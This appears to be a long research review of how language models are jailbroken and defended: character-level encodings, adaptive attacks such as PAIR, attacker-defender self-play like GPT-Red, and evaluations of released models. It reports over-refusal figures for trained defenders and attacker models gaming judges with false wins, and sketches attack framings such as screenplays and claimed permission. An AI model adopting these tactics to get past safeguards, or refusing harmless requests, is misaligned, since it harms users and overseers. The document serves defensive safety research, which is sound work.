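*LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (Li, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) measured how well refusals hold up when the text of a request changes but its meaning stays exactly the same. The study changed the characters in the text using simple, reversible rules, which preserve the original request, whereas a free rewrite can lose it.

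They first taught models to read and write the new form, some by fine-tuning and some with examples in the prompt. They then compared harmful answers to 100 AdvBench requests in ordinary text and in the new form:

| Model | How it learned the form | Harmful answers, ordinary text | Harmful answers, new form |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Fine-tuning | 13.3% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Examples in the prompt | 2.3% | 43.0% |
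| Claude 4 Sonnet | Examples in the prompt | 0.0% | 12.0% |

The models kept most of their ability to answer questions in the new form. Gemini 3 Flash lost at most 7.3 points on any of three tests of knowledge, science and mathematics, so this ability transferred much better than its refusals did.

The fine-tuning figure needs some caution because harmful examples made up about a tenth of GPT-4.1 mini's training data. A run on Llama-3-8B avoids this problem by training only on harmless examples in the new form. After training, the model gave harmful answers to 1.7% of requests in ordinary text and 40.3% in the new form. Before training, it scored zero on everything in the new form because it couldn't use the form at all.

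Mismatched generalisation predicts this pattern. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern beyond refusals. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with users' mistaken opinions 52.0% of the time in ordinary text and 68.7% in the new form.

Few users would write like this, and the study covers only character-level changes. Natural rewording seems to have a smaller effect, since 5% to 13% of requests that had been handled safely got through when paraphrased or translated in the earlier test. Li and colleagues also didn't train any model to refuse in the new form, so their study doesn't show how many examples would close the gap. Their results do suggest that developers should retest refusals whenever a model learns a new language or format.

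### Attackers who adapt

Attacks that adapt to the target model are often more successful, but adapting isn't always the reason. Cao and colleagues ran PAIR in two ways. In one, they prepared a set of prompts against GPT-4o mini and reused it on every model. In the other, PAIR adjusted its prompts to each model.

Against the Llama model trained on WildJailbreak, the reused prompts succeeded 55.3% of the time and the adjusted ones 67.1%. For Qwen, the rates were 66.1% and 72.2%. Adjusting the prompts to the target added 12 points for Llama and 6 for Qwen, but the reused prompts already succeeded more than half the time. The training had poorly covered PAIR's way of writing, whether or not the prompts were adjusted to the model.

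GPTFuzzer also adapts, yet the same training stopped nearly all its attacks. It searches among variations of human-written templates, and the trained models had learned to refuse most prompts of that kind. The success of an adaptive attack therefore depends on the range of prompts it can search as well as the feedback it gets. A defence that resists one adaptive method may still fail against another that searches different prompts.

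Training on WildJailbreak made PAIR less successful against Llama, but many attacks still worked. The measured success rate again depends on the judge. It fell from 73.8% to 67.1% when scored by Llama Guard, and from 41.9% to 31.0% when scored by HarmBench's classifier.

Adaptive tests can also reveal differences that static ones miss, as they did between the offline and on-policy versions of consistency training.

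### Checking the answer instead of the disguise

A defence may transfer better to new attacks if it doesn't have to recognise how a request is disguised. In "Answer-Then-Check", Cao and colleagues train a model to briefly summarise the answer it would naturally give, check the summary against safety policies, and only then answer or refuse. A screenplay can make a phishing request look like fiction, but a summary that lists lines a scammer could use would make the harm easier to spot.

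Their dataset contains about 80,000 examples. It combines WildJailbreak prompts with rewrites made by PAIR, PAP and GPTFuzzer, so later tests with those three methods don't hold out a family. ReNeLLM and TAP didn't contribute any training prompts. The table gives attack success on Llama-3.1-8B, again according to Llama Guard:

| Training | ReNeLLM | TAP | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9% | 57.5% | 73.8% |
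| WildJailbreak | 32.3% | 39.6% | 67.1% |
| Answer-Then-Check, supervised | 11.8% | 15.0% | 30.4% |
| Answer-Then-Check, reinforcement learning | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.2% |

Over-refusal also fell, from 6.7% before training to 5.0% with the supervised version and 3.2% with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning run used Llama Guard to score answers, which could have taught the model to satisfy that judge. Two other judges also rated the resulting model as very safe, so fitting to Llama Guard is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

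The researchers also trained a version on 63,000 WildJailbreak prompts without the other attack types. This version resisted several attacks better than a model given ordinary training on the full WildJailbreak set. Much of the improvement therefore came from checking the answer. Adding the other attack types improved resistance to TAP and ReNeLLM. Some of that gain may have come from TAP's similarity to PAIR, since both use an attacker model to revise prompts.

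The summary can itself contain harmful material, so a provider using the supervised version would have to hide it from users. Reinforcement learning reduces this problem by rewarding safe summaries as well as safe answers. The attacks in the table are general methods, and none was designed to defeat the checking step. An attacker who knew about the defence might try to make the model write a misleading summary.

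### Whether new jailbreaks mostly recombine old tactics

Dabas and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that if most new jailbreaks are made from old parts, a developer could eventually cover the useful parts in training and rely on the model to handle new combinations. If they are right, successive attacks could contain less and less that the training data doesn't already cover.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also describes jailbreaks as combinations of components. One component carries the harmful request, others add support such as a persona or a false authority, and others transform the text, for example by encoding it. Kang and colleagues found that the activations of differently worded jailbreaks overlap, which also suggests that a model may process many disguises in much the same way.

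But the same sources also give reasons for doubt. The leaderboard's list of techniques is explicitly incomplete, because the range of jailbreaks is "large and evolving", and does not yet include dynamic attacks. The directions that Kang and colleagues kept leave out 27% of the variation among their prompts. Most of that may be noise, but an attacker needs to find only one direction that the training missed.

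The chat-log data allows a rough estimate of how incomplete a list of tactics can be. The WildTeaming researchers found 2,526 clusters of tactics in one collection and 3,903 in the other, with about 740 in both. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of an animal population from two catches. If the two collections were independent samples in which every tactic was equally likely to appear, the total would be about

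2,526 × 3,903 / 740 ≈ 13,300,

more than twice the 5,688 clusters found. The true number could be lower if the clustering split single tactics into several, or higher if both collections tended to miss the same rare ones. Many of the missing tactics might also be close relatives of known ones, which a trained model could already handle.

Adding more attack families doesn't always help, either. Zhou and colleagues put examples from different families in Ministral-3-8B's prompt and measured a combined score for safety and helpfulness. The score was 0.196 without examples, and it averaged 0.618 with two random families and 0.534 with four. Each average covers only five random choices of families, so the drop may be due to chance, but the results don't support the idea that protection grows steadily as a developer adds families.

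The opposing argument is that a developer has to finish training a model before releasing it, and an attacker can then study it for as long as they like. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues found that attacks tailored to particular defences defeated most of the published defences they examined.

Both sides can cite past-tense rewriting, because it can be seen as a new attack or as part of an old one. An earlier attack called Crescendo leads a model towards a harmful subject over several turns, and one of its published examples ended with a question about how people had made something "back then". The past tense was therefore not entirely new, but GPT-4o was still vulnerable to it, and it apparently took a separate study to show that changing the tense was often enough by itself.

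If the categories are broad enough, almost any new jailbreak looks in hindsight like a recombination of known tactics. "Rewording" would cover putting a request in the past tense, translating it or turning it into a screenplay, but a developer couldn't use that category to decide which training examples to write. The recombination argument is useful only if a list of tactics made before an attack appears can produce training data that stops it. A fair test would train a model on the attacks known by a certain date, then measure how often later attacks succeed and how often the model refuses harmless requests.

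The two positions also partly concern different attackers. A person who copies a jailbreak from a website will usually use familiar tactics, and broad coverage can stop many of those attempts. Someone with time, skill and many attempts can search for attacks that the training missed. Broad coverage may still make that search take more time and resources, which gives a developer more chances to notice it.

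## Training an attacker alongside the model

During training, a developer can search for a model's remaining weaknesses by teaching a second model to attack it. The second model learns to produce new rewrites of harmful requests as the old ones stop working.

A fixed set of rewrites becomes less useful as training succeeds, because the model learns little from prompts it already refuses every time. The model still has other weaknesses, and each update to it can create new ones. *MART* (2023), an early training loop of this kind, therefore updated its attacker as the defended model changed. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained models on a fixed set of attacks. The models soon gave almost no harmful answers to those attacks, but they improved much less on other tests.

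### How the loop works

Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker model rewrites a direct request.
2. The defender, which is the model the developer wants to protect, answers the rewrite.
3. A judge scores the answer.
4. Training makes the attacker's more successful rewrites and the defender's safer answers more likely.

Liu and colleagues write this as a two-player game. Let π_A be the attacker, π_D the defender, and r(x, y) the judge's score for answer y to prompt x, from −1 (worst) to 1 (best). The objective is

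min over π_A, max over π_D of E[r(x, y)], where x ~ π_A and y ~ π_D(· | x).

E stands for the average, which the attacker tries to lower and the defender tries to raise.

In theory, the game guarantees safe responses if training reaches an equilibrium, where neither model could do better by changing alone. Suppose a bare refusal scores 0. The defender could always get 0 by refusing everything, so its average score at equilibrium is at least 0. The attacker already uses the prompts that lower the score most, so no other prompt can push it below 0 either. The defender would therefore give every possible prompt a response that the judge considers safe. Real training doesn't reach this equilibrium exactly.

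Suppose the attacker writes four versions of the phishing request. The judge scores each answer from 1 (a refusal or a safe alternative) to 5 (exactly the harmful help requested), as in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026). The attacker's reward is (score − 1)/4, and the defender's reward is 1 minus that amount. The scores in this example are invented.

| Rewrite | Judge's score | Attacker's reward | Difference from average |
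|---|---|---|---|
| Screenplay scene | 4 | 0.75 | +0.50 |
| Staff training course | 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Claimed permission | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Rival chatbot with no rules | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |

Training makes the attacker more likely to write the screenplay again and less likely to write the last two rewrites. The defender then answers the screenplay four times, with scores of 4, 4, 1 and 1. Its rewards are 0.25, 0.25, 1 and 1, so training makes the two safe answers more likely.

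Some rounds later, the screenplay also scores 1, and the training course is the best rewrite in the group. The attacker shifts towards it, and the defender starts learning about a different weakness. If every rewrite scored 1, neither model would learn anything from this request.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI's July 2026 paper *GPT-Red* describes an attacker of the same name, which started from GPT-5.5 and trained against a varied group of defenders. OpenAI trained it with roughly as much computation as it uses for reinforcement learning on a recent production model. In each round, GPT-Red can test drafts on a defender, see the replies and revise before submitting the one attack that counts.

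The work focuses on prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text meant to override instructions that the model should follow. The text can be in the chat itself (direct injection) or in a document, web page or tool result that the model reads (indirect injection).

OpenAI also built training environments for jailbreaks that target refusals. Some allow the attacker a single turn, while others let it steer the conversation over several turns before making the harmful request. For example, a conversation about debugging software might turn into a request for help with malware.

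A rubric scores how close the defender's answer comes to a maximally harmful answer for the targeted violation. The attacker is trained to raise this score, and the defender is trained to lower it by refusing or giving safe help. The attacker gets credit for partial success, so if a fully harmful phishing script had ten usable elements and the defender wrote a scene containing three of them, the attacker might score 0.3. A rewrite that no longer asks for the original harm should score low, because the rubric covers only the targeted violation.

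Two filters are meant to reject attacks that could count as successes without posing a realistic threat. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation. The answer might contain harmful text, but the user would learn nothing new from it. The other filter rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation with a user. This should stop the attacker from learning to write strange text that happens to confuse the defender or the judge. It may also exclude some real attacks, since people do send encoded requests and other odd prompts.

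### What GPT-Red achieved

The paper gives no separate figure for how much the refusal environments improved a defender. The closest evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which reports a test with jailbreaks that adapt over several turns. Without the extra safeguards that OpenAI uses in production, the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

That result doesn't show that the refusal environments failed. The paper's description of GPT-5.6's training mentions only GPT-Red's prompt injections. The paper also notes that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks and on attacks over several turns. OpenAI calls the jailbreak results directional because it is still changing the test.

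The gains against prompt injection are much clearer. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-Red* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. An early version of the attacker learned to imitate the defender's reasoning, and such attacks worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Indirect injections succeeded more often against Sol, 3.77% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

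Some of these figures measure resistance to an attacker that GPT-5.6 had already trained against, GPT-Red. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 on whole datasets and a domain left out of its training, and on attacks stronger than those it had trained on. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and up to 89%. It also resisted all the human-written attacks in a set from a 2025 competition, although their writers had been targeting other models.

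The announcement says that GPT-5.6's normal abilities were unaffected and that OpenAI tested for over-refusal, but it gives no figures for either, so outsiders can't check how much of the added robustness came with more refusals of legitimate requests.

### Comparisons with fixed attacks

Self-RedTeam, a training loop built by Liu and colleagues, provides the most direct comparison with fixed attacks at similar compute. A single model plays both attacker and defender, with instructions setting its role, and it generates private reasoning before each message. The researchers compared this self-play with reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attacks, starting both from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In some runs they also mixed in supervised training on ordinary conversations to keep the model's answers useful.

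| Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, WildGuardTest | Attack success, HarmBench jailbreaks | Attack success, DAN | Look-alikes answered | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 16.9% | 13.1% | 21.7% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 9.4% | 8.3% | 12.2% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 5.4% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks and ordinary conversations | 50.5% | 12.2% | 8.4% | 10.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
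| Self-play and ordinary conversations | 37.2% | 8.0% | 6.4% | 10.6% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

Self-play made the model safer on most of these tests, but the model also refused slightly more harmless requests. Adding ordinary conversations to the training restored the quality of its everyday answers but reversed part of the safety gain. On DAN prompts, it removed self-play's advantage over training on fixed attacks.

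The two versions with ordinary conversations also took similar amounts of time. On Llama-3.1-8B, self-play took 3 hours 32 minutes and fixed attacks took 3 hours 35 minutes. Without the ordinary conversations, self-play took 44% to 48% longer. However, the comparison covers only one fixed set of attacks, and a more varied set might have done better.

WildJailbreak's variants still worked far more often after self-play than they did on the Llama 2 model trained on such variants. They were a harder test of transfer for self-play, which started only from direct prompts.

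Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue against using one model as both attacker and defender, because a model that can write harmful attacks on request is unsafe. Their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models. On Qwen2.5-7B it cut attack success on WildJailbreak variants from 69.6% to 8.5%, compared with 41.1% for Self-RedTeam. For this comparison, they used the published Self-RedTeam model and didn't match the two methods' compute.

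They also tested how much the attacker's learning contributes. In one run, the attacker learned only to produce the right format and never got better at jailbreaking. Attack success on WildJailbreak still fell to 16.6%, and on HarmBench jailbreaks it was 5.1%, compared with 4.7% with a trained attacker. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the defender on new rewrites, and improving the attacker added a smaller gain. *GPT-Red* reports a similar experiment on direct prompt injections, in which trained attackers produced more robust defenders than frozen attackers did.

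The results against adaptive attacks are promising. PAIR, the attack that revises its prompt after each reply, succeeded on 42.5% of requests against the original Llama-3.1-8B and on 9.1% after AdvGame training. After Cao and colleagues' ordinary training on WildJailbreak, PAIR succeeded on 31.0%, as scored by HarmBench's classifier. The two studies used different settings. AdvGame training also made the model refuse far more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

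### An attacker with too few tricks

An attacker that succeeds with one tactic gains little by finding others. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. When the attacker and defender trained together through self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. By a measure that gives less weight to rarely used tactics, the attacker used 4.6 tactics under self-play, compared with 1.9 against the fixed defender. That is still few compared with the 35 categories the researchers used to classify tactics.

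Training the defender alongside the attacker doesn't always prevent this collapse. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained both models at Microsoft, and their attacker still settled on a narrow set of framings. They tried two methods that make the attacker's choice of words less predictable, but an attacker can vary its wording and still write every prompt as a screenplay. One method increased variety slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the main strategy unchanged.

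Training against the researchers' strongest attacker cut attack success on Qwen2.5-7B from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on DAN prompts. The narrow range of attacks may explain the difference. The researchers suggest rewarding the attacker for strategies it hasn't used recently, or adding jailbreaks from other sources to the defender's training. *MTSA* (2025), a training loop for multi-turn attacks, already rewards its attacker for diversity.

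Another remedy is to use several opponents. In OpenAI's early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Training against many defenders with different strengths encouraged it to look for each one's weakness. When the researchers replayed successful attacks against other defenders, many failed, so the attacker wasn't relying on a single trick that worked on all of them. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) had earlier used populations of both attackers and defenders, and also found more varied attacks than with a fixed opponent.

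The attacker can also be too weak for the defender to learn from it. Safety-trained models often refuse to write jailbreaks, so *MAGIC* (2026) first fine-tunes its attacker to write them. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that several uncensored models were poor attackers, so removing refusals isn't enough. If both sides started untrained, the defender quickly dominated, since deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. Skipping the attacker's initial training raised average attack success on WildJailbreak from 21.8% to 32.1%, though results varied widely between runs.

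### A judge that rewards false wins

A judge's mistakes do more damage in a loop than in a fixed dataset, because the attacker learns to repeat whatever the judge rewards. Mistakes also make up a larger share of the rewarded attacks as the defender improves. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures as successes. If 200 of 1,000 attacks work, it rewards 180 successes and 16 failures. If only 10 work, it rewards 9 successes and about 20 failures, so roughly two-thirds of the attacker's rewarded examples are mistakes.

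Several of these training loops have produced false wins. In Self-RedTeam's comparison run with a fixed defender, only about 60% of the attacker's rewrites kept the original prompt's harmful or harmless label. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker sometimes answered the harmful request itself instead of trying to get the defender to answer it. The researchers set one of the attacker's rewards to zero when its message contained signs of an answer, such as headings or numbered lists. They also gave the defender no reward when it replied to an English request in a non-Latin script, which could confuse the judge.

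Paulus and colleagues argue that if the attacker's reward is simply the opposite of the defender's, the attacker can also win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither useful help nor a good refusal. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender helps with a harmful request or declines a harmless one.

AdvGame's judge compares two answers and picks the better one. When the judge scored each answer separately instead, rewards looked higher during training, but attack success on HarmBench rose from 4.7% to 14.1%. A developer comparing the two versions by training rewards alone would therefore have chosen the one more vulnerable to attacks.

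In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of false win while attacking safeguards for financial services. In one task, the attacker had to get a given piece of personal data past a detector. If the attacker left the data out, the detector found nothing and so appeared to have failed. Their system now checks that the data is there before counting a win.

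The other kind occurs when the judge counts an unrelated failure as a success. In the researchers' example, the goal is to get a cake recipe, but the reply reveals someone's contact details and the judge counts it as a win. The researchers give the judge the specific goal and reject such wins. Even so, their review confirmed that the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, credited some attacks that hadn't achieved the goal. They have tested alternative judges on recorded answers, but not yet inside the training loop.

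Testing the finished model with a different judge helps detect this problem. Self-RedTeam used WildGuard as its judge during training. When the researchers attacked the resulting 14B model with PAIR and scored its responses with HarmBench's classifier, attack success still fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, so the model had learned more than how to get good scores from WildGuard.

### A defender that refuses everything

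A defender that sees only attacks can win by refusing every prompt. GPT-Red's harm rubric can't prevent this on its own, because a refusal gets the lowest possible harm score whether or not it was necessary. The prompt injection environments discourage it by also requiring the defender to complete its original task. When training a model to refuse harmful requests, the developer has to add harmless prompts or another reward for being helpful.

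Self-RedTeam and AdvGame also have the attacker rewrite harmless prompts, and they reward it when the defender wrongly refuses one. The harmless look-alikes therefore get harder along with the attacks. *Peer Pressure* (2026) instead takes its look-alikes from WildJailbreak, and they make up 30% of the mix. Bullwinkel and colleagues use undisguised harmless prompts, which are easier to tell apart from jailbreaks.

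None of these designs reliably prevents over-refusal. After AdvGame training, Qwen2.5-7B still answered 94.4% of WildJailbreak's look-alikes, but Llama-3.1-8B answered only 69.9%, down from 98.8%. With Self-RedTeam, the same Llama model answered 93.6% when it could reason privately first and 52.8% when it couldn't. In the Microsoft experiments, replacing a 7B attacker with a 14B one made the defender safer but lowered the share of look-alikes it answered from 95.6% to 88.8%.

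Comparisons of over-refusal between loops can also mislead when the scoring differs. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their defenders answered 93.6% to 95.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts and AdvGame's answered 81.2%. But they took the AdvGame figure from Paulus and colleagues, who used stricter scoring. The untrained model scored 82.4% in that paper and 95.6% in Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, so each method lowered the score by at most two percentage points from its own baseline.

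## What released models show

Ai2 has published the fullest public record of training released models on jailbreak-style variants. It helped create WildJailbreak, then trained its Tülu and Olmo models on it. Ai2 publishes its training data and its models' scores after each stage of training, so outsiders can check whether the protection against jailbreaks lasts until release.

### Tülu 3 and OLMo 2

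*Tulu 3* (2024) describes a family of chat models that Ai2 built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. The fine-tuning data contained 939,344 prompts. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix supplied 50,000 each, and another 10,983 came from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out, such as unsafe or unanswerable ones. The three collections made up about 12% of the data. WildJailbreak also supplied prompts for the preference training that followed.

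A version of the 8B model trained without any of the three collections averaged 74.7 out of 100 on six safety tests, compared with 93.1 for the full version. Its other abilities were roughly the same. The safety data clearly helped, but this comparison doesn't show how much the jailbreak-style variants contributed because, unlike the controlled WildJailbreak experiment, it also removed direct requests and harmless prompts.

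The scores may also be slightly too high. For every other skill, the researchers set aside tests that they didn't look at during development, but they had none for safety. They removed training prompts that shared a lot of wording with a test prompt, which took out 0.7% of WildJailbreak. This doesn't catch test prompts that come from the same rewriting procedure but have new wording.

The finished models were easier to jailbreak than the same models straight after fine-tuning. In the table, higher scores mean safer models, and Meta's own chat models are included for comparison.

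| Model | DAN | JailbreakTrigger | WildJailbreak | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, after fine-tuning | 88.3 | 95.8 | 86.7 | 98.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after preference training | 69.7 | 87.0 | 81.1 | 94.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B, finished | 62.0 | 85.5 | 78.8 | 94.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 45.0 | 78.8 | 65.6 | 82.8 |
| Tülu 3 70B, after fine-tuning | 93.7 | 95.3 | 88.6 | 98.8 |
| Tülu 3 70B, after preference training | 69.0 | 87.0 | 86.3 | 97.8 |
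| Tülu 3 70B, finished | 67.7 | 86.7 | 86.2 | 97.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 80.0 | 71.0 | 59.2 | 80.6 |

The finished 8B model failed to refuse 38.0% of DAN prompts, up from 11.7% after fine-tuning. For the 70B model, the figure rose from 6.3% to 32.3%. Scores on HarmBench's direct requests fell by only 3.7 points for the 8B model and 1.0 point for the 70B model, so a developer who tested only direct requests would have missed most of the drop in refusals.

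Most of the drop on DAN prompts came during preference training, even though that stage also used WildJailbreak prompts. The preference labels came from comparing different models' answers to the same prompt, which may have favoured helpful answers over refusals. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that refusals learned from variants will last through the rest of training.

Whether Tülu 3 does better than Meta's models also depends on the attack. The finished Tülu 3 70B beat Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which started from the same base model, on three of the four tests but refused fewer DAN prompts.

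Ai2 reused much of this data for its next model family, OLMo 2. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting which texts a model was trained on, describes OLMo 2's post-training as adapted from the Tülu 3 recipe. The 7B and 13B models were fine-tuned on 939,344 prompts, and the 1B and 32B models on 866,138.

### Olmo 3

The next generation of models shows the risk of judging a model by the prompts in its training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) covers "Think" models, which reason at length before answering. The fine-tuning data for the 32B version included 40,002 WildJailbreak prompts, just under 2% of the total. Ai2 took its safety prompts from Tülu 3 but had the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 write new answers with reasoning.

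The model scored only 17.6 out of 100 on harmful prompts from WildJailbreak's test set after fine-tuning, and 25.6 at release. The released version failed on about three-quarters of the prompts, though it had trained on tens of thousands from the same source. If the test counts only refusals, as Tülu 3's did, some of those failures may be harmless answers, but that probably doesn't explain such a low score.

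The R1 answers that Olmo was trained on are a likely weak point. If R1 complied with some of the disguised requests, Olmo would have learned to do the same. Ai2's main filters removed examples for problems such as unclear licences, unfinished reasoning and repetition, and the paper doesn't list a check that R1 had refused the harmful requests. DeepSeek's own 32B model trained on R1's answers had an overall safety score of 63.6, close to Olmo's 64.8 after fine-tuning, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

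Preference training raised the overall safety score only slightly, to 65.3. For each prompt, Ai2 used an answer from Qwen3-32B as the preferred one and an answer from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected one. This pairing is meant to teach better reasoning. On a harmful request, though, the stronger model's answer isn't necessarily safer, and it could even be more useful to an attacker.

The largest improvement came later, when Ai2 continued the same reinforcement learning run from 750 steps to 2,300 and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. The score on harmful WildJailbreak prompts rose from 25.6 to 71.7, and the overall safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. These gains were unexpected because the roughly 100,000 prompts for this stage covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate safety category.

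Some of the chat prompts may have been harmful, and the paper doesn't isolate the cause of the gain. But Ai2 trained for longer on the same prompts between the versions, and an outsider who saw only the two scores could easily have guessed that it had added jailbreak data instead.

Ai2 tested the effect of adding safety data to a small fine-tuning mixture. The average score on nine tests of general ability rose from 39.2 to 40.9, which suggests that the safety data did not reduce general ability overall. None of the nine tests measured safety, so the experiment does not show whether the data made the model safer.

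### What other developers disclose

Other developers have published parts of their training methods. NVIDIA reports using jailbreak prompts in the safety data for Nemotron 3 Nano, and Reflection AI reports the same for Beam. OpenAI's account of training GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks covers only prompt injections, and the consistency-training experiment on Gemini 2.5 Flash doesn't show how Google trained the version it released.

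These accounts help establish that developers use jailbreak-style data, but they don't show what each dataset contributed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that developers of the most complex models haven't released full details. It also describes leading models as the product of many rounds of training, sometimes with specialised models merged together. Even if a developer named every safety dataset, outsiders would still have to guess how those rounds affected refusals.

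### Independent tests in late 2026

Outside testers can measure how a finished model behaves, regardless of what its developer discloses. On December 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced a Safety Index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It includes four public evaluations and the benchmarking firm's own test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques.

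One public evaluation, *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), uses 500 adversarial prompts written by experts about national security and public safety. Each prompt has its own rubric of four to seven questions for judging the answer. Another evaluation is based on OR-Bench, which tests for over-refusal.

The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out areas such as data privacy, where the right answer depends heavily on context. This narrow scope makes the scores easier to interpret, but a model could do well on the index and still handle dual-use requests badly.

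The overall score is a mean that counts refusing harmful requests more heavily than answering harmless ones. Like the combined score in the WildJailbreak experiment, it can be similar for a model that refuses too much and one that refuses too little, so readers still need to see the two rates separately.

In September 2026, Scale AI, which tests models for developers and other clients, found a wide gap between open and closed models. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the test, which used 1,849 single-message prompts on six models. People wrote the prompts to cover eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. The leading open-weight model gave a violating answer to 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model did so for under 16%, and the best two did so for under 1%.

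A judge model counted an answer as a violation only if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. A general explanation of ransomware wouldn't count, but a working program could. Scale AI's graders also rate a disguised request by what it asks for, so claiming to be a penetration tester (someone hired to find security holes) doesn't change the rating. They rate the request before reading the answer, because a harmless answer can make the request look innocent.

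The violation rates don't include mistaken refusals, which matter a lot here because most people who ask for security tools are developers, students or defenders. The test also used fixed single messages, so it doesn't show how well the models would resist someone who revised a prompt after each refusal.

Safeguards also differ among closed models. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading commercial models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300.

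The security company Gray Swan has newer figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including results for 54 models on requests for help with chemical weapons. It uses both single-message attacks and longer conversations, and keeps its test prompts private so that they stay out of training data. A single attempt had a 1.4% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 would be 25% and 69% respectively, though a model's provider can suspend an account that keeps trying.

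The US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) concluded that no generative AI system at the time was immune to malicious use, even with safeguards.

### Why the scores don't show what training achieved

Closed services usually add safeguards around the model. The developer may run classifiers on the user's prompt and the model's answer, and monitor accounts for repeated attacks. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developers' own services and runs open-weight models itself without safety classifiers. That is a sensible way to measure what a motivated attacker could get from each, but it compares open-weight models alone with closed models plus their filters.

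Let s be the share of jailbreak prompts to which the model itself would give a harmful answer, and let m be the share of those cases that the other safeguards miss. The user then gets a harmful answer to a share

s × m

of the prompts. For an open-weight model running alone, m = 1.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one company doesn't train on jailbreak-style variants, and its model would answer 40% of a test set harmfully. Its filters miss 5% of those cases, so users get harmful answers to 2% of the prompts. Another company trains on variants, which cuts its model's rate from 40% to 10%, and then releases the weights, so testers can run the model without filters. An outside test would show 2% for the first company and 10% for the second, even though the training had stopped three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The test results alone couldn't rule out such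 a case.

Separating the model's own refusals from the provider's blocks would only partly help. If a filter blocks a prompt before it reaches the model, there is no way to tell whether the model would have refused. The prompts that do reach the model may also be better disguised, which would make the model look worse at refusing than it is.

Even without filters, models differ in many ways besides their safety data. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference remains when the safety training is the same. They started with 75 base models of one billion parameters, three trained separately on each of 25 pretraining datasets. They fine-tuned each base model on the Tülu 3 data and then applied preference training, and did this twice with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 finished models.

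The models still differed in how often they failed to refuse jailbreaks. Pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variation, the particular base model trained on that data for 32%, and the order of the later training examples for 19%. The margins of error are wide (12% to 70% for pretraining data), but differences in safety data can't explain any of the variation.

These shares imply that two models with different pretraining data would typically differ about 2.3 times (√(100/19)) as much as two copies of one base model trained on the same examples in different orders. Commercial models usually also differ in size and training methods, so comparing two of them is little help in measuring the effect of one safety dataset.

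The weaknesses also varied from model to model. Chang and colleagues tested 91 jailbreak templates on pairs of models. When the two models came from separate pretraining runs on the same data, the same template worked best against both in only 27% of pairs. When they differed only in the order of the later training examples, the figure was 67%. Tests that use only a few templates could therefore rank the same two models differently, depending on which templates they include. These models were very small, and larger ones might share more weaknesses.

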